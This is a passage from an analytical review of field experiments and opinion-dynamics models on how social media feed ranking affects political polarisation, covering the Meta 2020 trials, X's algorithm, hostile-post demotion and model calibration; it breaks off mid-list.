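Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They expected this to reduce both affective and issue polarisation. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms, and some moved to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. Yet these users did not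 differ significantly from the control group in either kind of polarisation, knowledge of the election, or turnout.

However, the chronological feed hardly changed how one-sided people's feeds were. Like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of what these Facebook users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group, and sources from the other side supplied 18.7%, compared with 20.7%. Among posts from sources with a clear leaning, 72% therefore came from the user's own side under both feeds. This share roughly corresponds to h in the two-group model, which predicts no change in the gap between its two groups if h stays the same.

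Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, altered that proportion directly. In a sample of 23,377 Facebook users, over the same three months, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, political or not, lower in the treatment group's feeds. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2% of what this group saw. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the space than opposing sources did, so the like-minded share of posts from sources with a clear leaning fell from 72% to somewhere between 55% and 64%.

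Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of the eight attitudes they measured, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, but not smaller ones.

Political posts also made up only about 7% of the median user's feed, so the treatment removed roughly one like-minded political post for every eighty posts in the feed. Participants engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw, which may have offset some of the reduction. For ethical reasons, the researchers only made feeds less like-minded, so the trial did not test the effect of a more one-sided feed.

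The project also tested removing particular kinds of content. Iyer reports that hiding all reshared content cut the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%, again with no significant difference in polarisation. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, removed political advertisements from the feeds of some of them for the six weeks before the election, and detected no effects. Most of the presidential advertisements targeted a party's own supporters, whose support had little room to grow.

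The newest of these papers, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), describes a trial that removed about 70% of the content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. The removal had no measurable effect on attitudes, including polarisation. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, examines the trial in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The trial had nearly 16,000 participants, but it removed only about three of the 250 posts a typical Facebook user saw each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, so undetected falsehoods stayed in the feed. The heaviest consumers of such sources did not change their attitudes either, although the estimate for them is less precise.

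### Meta's emergency measures

The control groups in these trials saw an altered version of Facebook's ordinary feed for part of the time. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues did not report. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of these changes in a separate set of Facebook data. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the trial.

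Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. They acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues respond that the ranking system changed during the trial, which affects the comparison itself. Readers could conclude from the reported difference that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, when part of that protection may have been temporary.

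If the emergency measures had lowered untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% for the full three months, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown 22% less of it than the chronological feed (0.591/0.76 ≈ 0.78). The measures covered only about half of the trial, so the ordinary difference was probably larger. This estimate from the published figures is rough because the two teams define untrustworthy sources differently and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

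The effect on the polarisation results is less clear. If misinformation polarises people, a control feed with less of it than usual could have hidden a benefit of the chronological feed. However, a trial that removed about 70% of untrustworthy content found no measurable effect on attitudes, so a temporary fall of 24% is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit. That trial isn't independent evidence, because it ran during the same election with the same measures in force.

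Meta's role is a further reason for caution. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous and transparent but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's cooperation because users could choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. They paid participants to stay on a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. The final sample was 4,965 active users in the United States, 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned setting always or most of the time.

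Before the trial, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created separate tests of switching the algorithm on and off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For attitudes, positive numbers indicate a more conservative position.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
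| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

The effect of switching the algorithm on has a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21 on the combined index of attitudes. The effect is small but visible in the raw answers. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed.

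Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect on any of the attitudes measured. Fully reversing the effect of switching it on would have moved the index by −0.12, which is outside the confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 implied by the published p-value. The asymmetry also looks real, because if the two switches had equal and opposite effects, estimates this far apart would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

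Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarisation, which Gauthier and colleagues combined in one measure. For switching on, the interval extends only about 0.04 standard deviations on either side of zero. Seven weeks of the algorithm therefore changed people's views on Ukraine and Trump's legal troubles without detectably changing their party or how much they disliked the other one.

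Opinion polarisation is harder to judge from this trial, because the index measures only the shift in the average. But nearly all of the change came from Republicans and Independents. If that pattern is real, the gap in opinions between them and Democrats must have widened, even though affective polarisation stayed the same. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to compare such groups reliably.

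The shift towards conservative positions may also be specific to the place and time. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), considers it a by-product of ranking for engagement. He argues that the same kind of algorithm could plausibly favour other politics in another country.

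### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and some users start following those accounts. When the algorithm is turned off, posts from these accounts still appear in the chronological feed.

The researchers checked this with lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Switching the algorithm on increased how much participants followed conservative political activists by 0.18 standard deviations, but did not significantly affect how much they followed liberal accounts. Switching it off had no significant effect on either.

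They then compared the contents of participants' chronological feeds at the end of the trial. For people who had started on the chronological feed, exposure to the algorithm raised the share of posts by conservative accounts by 9.0 percentage points, or 60%, with a wide confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points. No such difference existed before the trial.

This could explain why earlier trials found so little. The users whom Guess and colleagues moved to a chronological feed had already been using a ranked one, and may have been following accounts, pages and groups they had found through it. A chronological feed would keep showing them that material. If so, the Meta trial measured the effect of turning the algorithm off after it had already had most of its influence on people's choices.

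Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit this explanation, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another trial, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the significance threshold set in advance. Deactivation removes much more than political posts, so these results cannot confirm the mechanism.

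No participant in the X trial switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that its effects persist comes from comparing different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were more often college graduates and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to adjust for such differences and still found the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could produce it.

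Followed accounts may not explain the whole shift in attitudes. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed. Unless those few users changed their views a great deal, some of the shift must have come directly from recommended posts. That part should fade once the posts stop, unless the opinions persist without them. A trial could separate these explanations by switching the algorithm on and later off for the same people and measuring both their opinions and the accounts they followed.

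### Showing fewer hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, which later appeared in *Science*, changed the amount of hostility in people's feeds rather than the feeds' political leaning, which may be the wrong feature to change. Their browser extension used a language model to check every political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. It counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

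The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three days as a baseline. The participants were 1,256 users of X, all Democrats or Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

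Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 points higher than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more rated it 2.48 points lower than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in such feelings in the United States. Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two effects went in opposite directions.

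Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the average feed before the trial. Removing almost all of them for a week raised warmth by roughly two degrees, an effect about as large as that of adding a quarter more. One possible reason is that the added posts came from the participant's own camp and so had unusual force, but the estimates are too imprecise for a close comparison.

In short surveys inside the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more hostile posts reported more. These emotional effects were no longer significant by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues did not measure how long the change in warmth towards the other party lasted. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few probably adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

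The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found an effect in the same direction in reactions to individual posts. Users felt better about their own side and worse about the other after reading posts selected by the engagement algorithm than after reading posts from a chronological timeline. Gauthier and colleagues, however, found no lasting equivalent after seven weeks of X's algorithm. This may be partly because a chronological feed also contains hostile posts, so the feeds differed less than in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which removed almost all such posts.

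### Six months of alternative rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the longest of these trials. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of users of Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. The sample was 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group, and the others received one of five rankings on all three platforms:

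- **Bridging posts moved up:** posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning appeared higher.
- **Bridging up, toxic down:** insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage also appeared lower.
- **Challenging stereotypes:** posts in which liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse, replaced other political content.
- **Diverse approval:** the replacements were posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
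- **Added news:** items from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests, made up as much as 15% of the feed.

Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings (p < 0.05). The index used to measure it combines feeling thermometers with how comfortable people would be having friends from the other party. The gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, because they became warmer towards opponents and cooler towards their own side.

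All five estimates were in the direction of less polarisation, but only those for adding news (−0.044) and for moving bridging posts up and toxic ones down (−0.042) were individually significant. Moving bridging posts up without demoting toxic ones had no significant effect, but the difference between the two rankings was not significant either.

The effects on other outcomes were mixed. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when their feeds included added news or content that challenged stereotypes. They did not know more about the news or show more empathy for opponents, and their support for partisan violence did not change. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive ranking does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

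Polarisation was one of ten primary outcomes the researchers registered in advance. Even if none had really changed, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one result that passed the 5% threshold. Three passed, which is unlikely to be luck alone, but a single result at that threshold deserves some caution. The number of responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed. The last survey was in mid-January 2025, so the attitude results cover at most four to five months of treatment.

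The measured effect may be an underestimate, because the extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Stray and colleagues also argue that the effect could last, since a platform can run a ranking indefinitely. They compare it with the results of a recent review of attempts to reduce partisan dislike, most of which were single encounters. The review found an average shift of 5.4 points but raised serious doubts about how long such shifts last.

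Stray and colleagues regard their 1.5 points as similar to the 2.1 points in Piccardi and colleagues' trial. The measures differ slightly, because the 2.1 points cover only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points also include cooler feelings towards one's own.

These small effects are consistent with the Meta trials. In an earlier Facebook experiment that Stray and colleagues describe, 0.03 standard deviations corresponded to 0.96 points on the thermometer scale. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations, which at that rate is almost four points, more than either later trial found. An effect as small as the one in the six-month trial could have gone undetected on Facebook in 2020.

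### Video recommendations and news subscriptions

Experiments on video recommendations have not found large effects either. Stray and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that short exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarisation in naturalistic experiments on YouTube. They also cite two experiments by Kelm and colleagues (2023) on algorithmically curated environments. Both studies used simulated platforms, and Stray and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to the services people use every day. A short session also gives a recommender little time to learn from a user, and gives the user little time to start following new accounts.

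Levy's (2021) Facebook experiment, the one with the effect of 0.96 points, changed the posts available for ranking but not the ranking itself. Levy asked users to subscribe to news organisations from the other side of politics, and affective polarisation fell slightly. Models with assimilation predict a fall, while models with repulsion predict a rise. Piccardi and colleagues note that some large field experiments that increased exposure to the other side reduced polarisation and others increased it.

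A news article from an opposing outlet may have a different effect from an insult by an opposing activist. The trials that changed the tone or quality of posts, by demoting hostile ones or adding credible news, produced the clearest reductions in affective polarisation. The Meta trial that made feeds less like-minded produced no detectable reduction.

### How ranking changes what people post

All of these trials change what a few thousand people read. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) argues that they miss a separate effect on the people who write posts. Ranking gives some messages more attention, writers learn what spreads, and the posts available to everyone gradually change. A ranked feed could therefore do harm even if switching it off for one reader changes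 nothing.

Suppose that years of ranking by engagement had raised the share of hostile posts on a platform from 5% to 10%. A researcher then gives a random group of users a chronological feed, while the others keep the ranked one. Both groups still read posts by authors who learned to write for the ranked feed, so both see more hostility than they would have seen on a platform without ranking. Because the trial measures only differences between the groups, it would miss this shared increase, however many people took part.

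According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues raised a version of this problem themselves, noting that the posts in a chronological feed came from friends whose own feeds still used the algorithm. Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of the Meta trial, which could not detect changes in what people produce. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and argues that social media's largest effect by far is the feedback audiences give to people who make content.

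This argument depends on several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that divisive posts attract more engagement. Stray and colleagues cite several studies that found this for sensational, moralising, toxic and hostile posts, including a field experiment that supports a causal link for toxic posts. But Piccardi and colleagues found that although political posts got more engagement than other posts, hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Their results suggest that ranking would reward people for posting about politics, but not for being hostile.

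Authors must also respond to the reward. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that people seek attention and status, and so repeat the behaviour that an algorithm rewards. It uses the history of Facebook's algorithm to show that changing what a platform optimises can change how people behave, and that engineers have little control over the outcome. Stray and colleagues say other researchers have observed creators changing their behaviour in response to algorithms. This is good reason to believe that authors adapt, but it does not show how much of today's hostile content exists because of ranking.

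The last step is the effect of the supply of posts on readers' attitudes. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, seeing 23% more hostile posts made people about 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party within a week, which gives an idea of how large this effect could be. If ranking had increased the supply of such posts by as much and the effect lasted, which are both guesses, the change in attitudes would be larger than the average effect of the alternative rankings in the six-month trial.

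Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would have a larger effect if a platform applied them to everyone, because journalists, politicians and other prominent authors would then have a reason to write more constructively. They also point to experiments in which less polarised users liked and shared posts that were less polarising.

Clementson's argument therefore explains how ranking could have a strong effect on public debate even if its effects on individual readers are weak, but it does not establish that the strong effect exists. Measuring that effect would require a trial that assigns whole communities, including authors as well as readers, to different rankings. The communities would need to have little contact with each other, and the trial would need to last long enough for authors to change what they write.

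## Testing the models against data

The feed trials tested whether changing people's feeds changes their opinions. The models also describe how people influence one another and how that influence shapes opinion across a population. Researchers can test such a model in three ways. They can measure how people respond to each other's opinions and compare the responses with the model's rule. They can adjust the model's parameters until its output resembles data from a platform. Or they can check its predictions against data they did not use to build or fit it. Starnini and colleagues call parameter estimation "calibration" and the testing of predictions "validation". Di Marco and colleagues see a persistent "validation gap" between simulation models and observations.

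### How people respond to disagreement

A like-minded feed can divide a population or protect it from division, depending on whether people move towards or away from opinions they disagree with. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, measured which way students in Groningen moved. In their first experiment, 89 participants gave their opinions on 31 issues on a scale from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's answer on one issue, with no other information about that person, and answered again. Repeating this with other people's answers on other issues produced 617 responses.

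Participants moved more towards the other person's answer when it was further from their own. The fitted equation gives an average shift of about 2 points at a distance of 20, 10 points at 50 and 17 points at 80. Participants who already agreed with the other person moved about 4 points away, but any move would have taken them away. Averaging models assume almost exactly this relationship between distance and shift.

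Some of the apparent influence could be measurement error. If nobody's opinion changes but answers vary randomly from one occasion to the next, a participant whose first answer happens to be unusually low will tend to look far from the other person, and then seem to move closer when answering again. If the other people's answers are as widely spread as the participants' own and unrelated to them, the slope (the shift per point of distance) equals half the share of the variance in answers that is random. If 10% of the variance were random, the slope would be 0.05. Takács and colleagues found a slope of roughly 0.3, which would require 60% of the variance to be random, so error probably explains only a small part of their result.

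In the second experiment, the researchers tried to make 100 students dislike their partner, for example by revealing that the partner had betrayed them in a game or sent them a stigmatising message. After seeing that partner's opinion, 58% of participants kept their answer, 33% moved towards the partner and 9% moved away. Without the manipulation, the figures were 58%, 35% and 7%. But the manipulation lowered average liking only from 60 to 57 out of 100, so the experiment is a weak test of how real hostility affects opinions.

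Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, came closer to the conditions of a feed. They recruited 199 Dutch Facebook users with an interest in politics and showed them screenshots of posts about development aid and tax deals for multinationals. If d is the distance between reader and post as a share of the scale, their rule is

shift towards the post = α·d − β·d²

where α is the persuasiveness of the post and β is how quickly influence weakens with distance. The shift turns into repulsion when d exceeds α/β. The estimates, 0.21 and 0.26, put that point at about 80% of the scale. A reader 40% of the scale away would move about 4% of the scale towards the post, and a reader at the opposite end would move 5% away.

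Keijzer and his co-authors acknowledge that the evidence for the repulsive part is weak. A rule without β predicted the answers just as well. Moral framing seemed to matter more than distance, and posts that used the moral language of the reader's own political side attracted readers from any distance. A week later, the framing no longer helped predict opinions. The average pull of the posts had, if anything, grown, for reasons the researchers could not explain. In a follow-up study, 272 people read short posts written by the earlier participants, and their opinions changed no more than those of a control group that read nothing.

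Other experiments support repulsion and reinforcement. Starnini and colleagues describe a Twitter experiment in which conservatives became more extreme after a bot showed them posts from the other side, which suggests repulsion. They also describe a British experiment in which people discussed immigration policy over video calls. Discussion in like-minded groups made opinions more extreme, as reinforcement predicts, and increased affective polarisation, while discussion in mixed groups reduced it. Assimilation has the most support in controlled experiments, but the effect of reading a stranger's numerical answer on a screen may not carry over to an argument with a political opponent.

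### Influence that nobody observed

Researchers using data from real networks usually know whom a person follows but not which posts that person noticed. Many studies therefore compare people's opinion changes with the average opinion of their contacts. This comparison can make attraction look like repulsion. For example, a reader whose opinion is 0 might have contacts who post opinions of −0.4, +0.6 and +0.7. If the reader notices only the post at −0.4 and moves a tenth of the way towards it, the reader's opinion becomes −0.04. The contacts' average is +0.3, so an analyst who uses the average would record a move away from the contacts.

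Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, built a model in which people attend to one source at a time and sometimes ignore it. They fitted it to 15 datasets, including those of Takács and colleagues, and tested it on opinion changes they had left out of the fitting. Allowing for unobserved attention improved the predictions on 14 of the 15. The full model also changed the answer to whether influence is proportional to distance in eight of the 14 datasets where a rule of influence predicted anything useful. In one of these eight, the first Groningen experiment, a curved rule predicted slightly better than a straight line once the model allowed for occasional large jumps in opinion.

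Among friends on the Russian network VKontakte, no rule of influence predicted opinion changes noticeably better than random drift. Thompson and colleagues also stress that their method measures how well other people's opinions predict a change but cannot show what caused it.

The critical size depends on whether people copy individuals, as in the voter model, or follow majorities. Starnini and colleagues model the chance of adopting an opinion as proportional to y^α, where y is the share of contacts who hold it. The voter model assumes α = 1. Some experiments suggest a lower value, which favours minorities, and others suggest a higher value, which favours majorities. One analysis they cite found conformist behaviour that was hard to distinguish from α = 1.

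### Measured responses in a simulated population

Keijzer and his co-authors put their estimates from the Facebook posts into a model of 50 agents with random starting opinions. At each step, an agent hears from another chosen at random from those closest to it in opinion. The size of the filter bubble is the number of agents in this group. In 10,000 runs, larger bubbles led to less polarisation, so if people respond as estimated, less personalisation would bring their opinions closer together.

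This is because repulsion was rare. It was estimated to begin when two opinions are 80% of the scale apart, and if opinions are spread evenly over the scale, only 4% of random pairs are further apart than that. But the 80% estimate is very uncertain. If β were one standard deviation higher and α unchanged, repulsion would begin at 51% of the scale, and 24% of pairs would start further apart than that.

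The simulation drew new values of α and β for every interaction, so high and low values averaged out within each run, which mostly hid this uncertainty. Drawing one pair per run would have shown how often the conclusion fails if the true response is more repulsive than the best estimate. The simulation also used the posts that had some effect and left out those from the follow-up study, which had none.

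### Fitting a model to retweets

Other researchers start from platform data. Oliveira, de Arruda and Moreno (2025), in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, modelled users who post new content with probability μ and otherwise repost something from their feed. A follower j receives a post from user i with probability

cos²( (π/2)·|bᵢ − bⱼ| + φ )

where bᵢ and bⱼ are their opinions, between −1 and +1, and φ represents the recommendation algorithm. Each follower who receives the post moves by a fixed amount Δ towards or away from it, with repulsion more likely at greater distances, and may then replace user i with a random new contact.

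They fitted μ, φ, Δ and the number of simulated steps to the sizes of retweet cascades (the number of users who shared the same post). One dataset covered the Brexit referendum (7,589 users and 19,963 cascades) and the other an Italian debate about vaccines (14,315 users and 43,923 cascades). The simulations started from the real networks but not from users' real opinions. The simulated and observed cumulative distributions of cascade size differed by at most about 0.4 percentage points for Brexit and 1.4 for vaccines. The fit was poor for the largest cascades, which reach the most people.

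Oliveira and colleagues then calculated a bimodality coefficient for the simulated opinions, which they had not fitted. Values above 5/9 (about 0.56) suggest two peaks. The coefficient was 0.89 for Brexit and 0.62 for vaccines. The vaccine result falls within the range of 0.60 to 0.67 that their group had previously measured in the real data, which is the best evidence for the model.

The fitted parameters are harder to believe. For Brexit, φ is 1.366, so a post has a 4% chance of reaching a follower with an identical opinion and about a 96% chance of reaching one whose opinion differs by 1. For vaccines, φ is 2.863, and the probabilities are 92% and 8%. The Brexit fit therefore implies that the feed hides posts users agree with, while the vaccine fit implies that the same platform's feed favours them. Both fits produce polarised opinions and realistic cascades, so cascade sizes are not enough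 to determine how the feed selected posts.

The fitted opinion changes are also very large. A single post moves a recipient by 19% of the scale in the Brexit fit and 36% in the vaccine fit, compared with average shifts of at most a few per cent for the Dutch Facebook posts. Oliveira and colleagues explain that Δ partly represents the passage of time, because the data are a sample of the real activity and a simulated step has no fixed duration. This is reasonable, but it means Δ is not an estimate of how strongly a post influences someone.

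Changes to the posting rules can turn consensus into polarisation. With one set of parameters, simulated users reached agreement when they posted only new content (μ = 1) but split into two camps when nine out of ten posts were reposts (μ = 0.1). In another experiment, two communities started with opinions of +1 and −1, and users could not change their contacts. Under the original rule, users sometimes posted content from the opposite extreme but rarely anything moderate. When Oliveira and colleagues barred users from posting anything more than 1 away from their own opinion, the camps dissolved once the share of new posts reached about 30%, unless the feed blocked nearly all communication. People do not usually count the posting rule or the share of new content as part of personalisation.

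Modellers have also used Twitter data to calibrate a comparison of how four feed algorithms affect misinformation and polarisation. Such comparisons could help a platform choose between designs, provided that the data constrain how opinions respond as well as how posts spread. In *The power of social networks and social media's filter bubble*, Chueca Del Cerro (2024) used real data only as a starting point, beginning one version of a model with survey answers from 2011 about Catalan and Spanish identity. Networks of like-minded people produced more polarisation than random ones, and a filtering algorithm increased it further. Realistic starting opinions make the simulation more relevant to Catalonia, but they do not test its rule for how people influence each other.

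### One distribution, several causes

Many models end with two camps, so finding two peaks in real opinions does little to distinguish between them. The table shows four populations, each with half its members at +0.4 and half at −0.4. As in the earlier models, w is the weight of the outside signal, h is the share of social input from one's own side, and b is the strength of biased assimilation. The last two columns give the camps' opinions after a platform intervenes.

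| Cause of the split | Settings | Same neutral signal for all | Even mix of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed feeds | w = 0.4, h = 0.5 | 0 | ±0.4 |
| Opposed upbringings | innate opinions with weight 0.4, h = 0.5 | ±0.4 | ±0.4 |
| Opposed feeds and separate contacts | w = 0.2, h = 0.81 | 0 | ±0.2 |
| Biased assimilation and separate contacts | b = 0.3, h = 0.86 | ±0.4 | 0 |

A survey would find the same distribution of opinions in all four cases. Data on contacts would separate the upper two rows from the lower two, but would not distinguish the effects of feeds from those of upbringing. Researchers can identify the cause only by changing something, such as the signal or the mix of contacts. The match between Baumann and colleagues' reinforcement model and Twitter data does not identify the cause either, although the model's link between activity and extremity is a more specific pattern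 than a distribution with two peaks.

Even the number of peaks in an opinion distribution can be misleading. Starnini and colleagues show that two groups with little overlap can combine into a distribution with a single peak, and that the same two-peaked distribution can arise because two groups disagree with each other or because each group is divided internally. A feed that separates the groups could have a large effect in the first case but hardly any in the second.

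### What the numbers on a scale mean

All of these comparisons treat opinions as numbers. Carpentras, Dinkelberg and Quayle (2020), in *A new degree of freedom for opinion dynamics models*, object that researchers must choose how to turn an opinion into a number before they can observe it, and that this choice can change how a model behaves. They demonstrate this using three models by Hegselmann and Krause, who introduced a well-known form of bounded confidence.

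Suppose three people answer 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 on a questionnaire, and each listens to anyone whose answer is within 0.35 of their own. The person in the middle listens to the one at 0.8 and ignores the one at 0.1. Squaring the answers keeps the people in the same order but moves them to 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the person in the middle now listens to the lower neighbour instead. If the questionnaire measures only the order of people's opinions, neither scale is more correct.

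The choice of scale can also make opinions look more polarised. If a population is spread evenly from −1 to +1 and each person's distance from neutral is replaced with its square root, +0.25 becomes +0.5 and −0.25 becomes −0.5. Everyone stays on the same side and in the same order, but more people are now near the two ends. The bimodality coefficient rises from 0.56, right at the threshold, to 0.75. Comparing a simulated coefficient with a measured one is therefore risky unless both use the same scale.

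Random measurement error also makes the models harder to test. *The sensitivity of the Deffuant model to measurement error* (2021) examines this problem in another bounded-confidence model, and *The psychometric house-of-mirrors* (2023) examines measurement distortions in agent-based models more generally. Bounded-confidence models are vulnerable because people in them influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.32, two people 0.30 apart influence each other, but an error of 0.03 in one answer can make the gap 0.33, and in the model they then have no influence on each other.

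Yes-or-no models avoid part of this problem because a vote is already a choice between two options. Testing them against votes still requires assuming that a vote expresses the opinion that spreads in conversation.

### Predictions nobody fitted

Some tests compare models with broad patterns in survey data. Starnini and colleagues report that in the European Social Survey, opinion distributions change less from year to year than they differ between countries or topics, although panel surveys show that individuals often change their answers. This fits models in which individuals keep changing their opinions while the overall distribution stays stable, including the noisy voter model and some recommender models. The survey distributions often have five peaks, with one at the centre, one at each extreme and one between the centre and each extreme. Most of the models here don't reproduce this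 shape because they produce only one, two or a few clusters.

According to Starnini and colleagues, a voter model reproduces how vote shares varied between counties in US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. A different model explains similar data by combining outside influence with contagion between people. These results support the general idea that people copy each other and respond to outside information, but the mechanism is again uncertain because two different models fit such similar data.

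The voter model with learning signals makes two more distinctive predictions. Populations above a critical size usually stay divided, and there is a limit to how uneven a lasting division can be. De Marzo and colleagues checked both in simulations, which confirm their calculations about the model but cannot show that people behave like its agents.

The limit is the easier of the two to test. In a polarised state, the mean opinion m must satisfy |m| < w/(1 − w). In the model, w equals the difference between how often the yes camp says yes and how often the no camp does. Researchers could therefore estimate w by asking the same people the same question many times, sorting them into camps by their early answers and comparing how often each camp says yes in the later ones. If they used the same answers for both steps, chance alone would create a difference between the camps.

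If w is measured at 0.3, the model allows a lasting majority of up to 71%. A majority above 80% is impossible whether or not the model is right, because the no camp must say yes less than half the time and the yes camp only 30 percentage points more often. Only a stable majority between 71% and 80% would therefore contradict the model. When opinions are firmly held, the test cannot contradict the model. For example, if one camp says yes 95% of the time and the other 5%, w is 0.9 and the model sets no limit on the size of the majority.

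A stronger test would look for two groups that lean the same way by different amounts. With fixed signals, w = 0.2 and 80% of people receiving yes signals, those people say yes 84% of the time and the rest 64%, permanently. With signals that learn, the second group's feeds would eventually switch to yes and the difference would disappear. A difference that lasted for years would count against the learning model and in favour of fixed influences.

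To test the critical size, researchers would need many separate populations of different sizes, all starting evenly divided and with the same w. Real platforms and countries are unsuitable because they differ in many other ways and nobody knows how many of their members effectively influence one another. Online experiments with groups of strangers are more promising. At w = 0.35, the formula gives a critical size of about 230 people, which is feasible for such an experiment.

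Finding that larger groups disagree more would not be enough to support the model, because random signals also keep large populations divided. A better test would compare feeds that learn with feeds that send each person yes or no at random. At w = 0.35, random signals prevent lasting agreement in groups of more than about six, so in groups of 50 the model predicts more consensus with the personalised feed than with the random one. Few people would expect this result, so observing it would be good evidence for the model.

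Such an experiment would have to measure w rather than set it. Showing people a personal feed item in 35% of rounds would give the right w only if they were as likely to adopt its opinion as another participant's. The model also assumes that agents copy whatever opinion they encounter, but more than half of the participants in the Groningen experiment did not change their answer at all. The predicted size would need recalculating for people this reluctant to change their answers.

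### From one person to everyone

Feed trials cannot fill this gap because most of them change the feeds of scattered individuals and leave everyone else's unchanged. Starnini and colleagues point out that changing an algorithm alters how people interact, so it does not affect each person in isolation.

The two-group averaging model shows how much this can matter. Suppose w is 0.2, people get 90% of their social input from their own group (h = 0.9), and a platform moves every signal half a unit towards the other side. The gap between the two groups' signals then narrows by one unit.

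1. A single person who gets the new feed, while everyone else keeps the old one, moves by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Adding up this effect for both sides suggests that the gap in opinions will shrink by 0.2.
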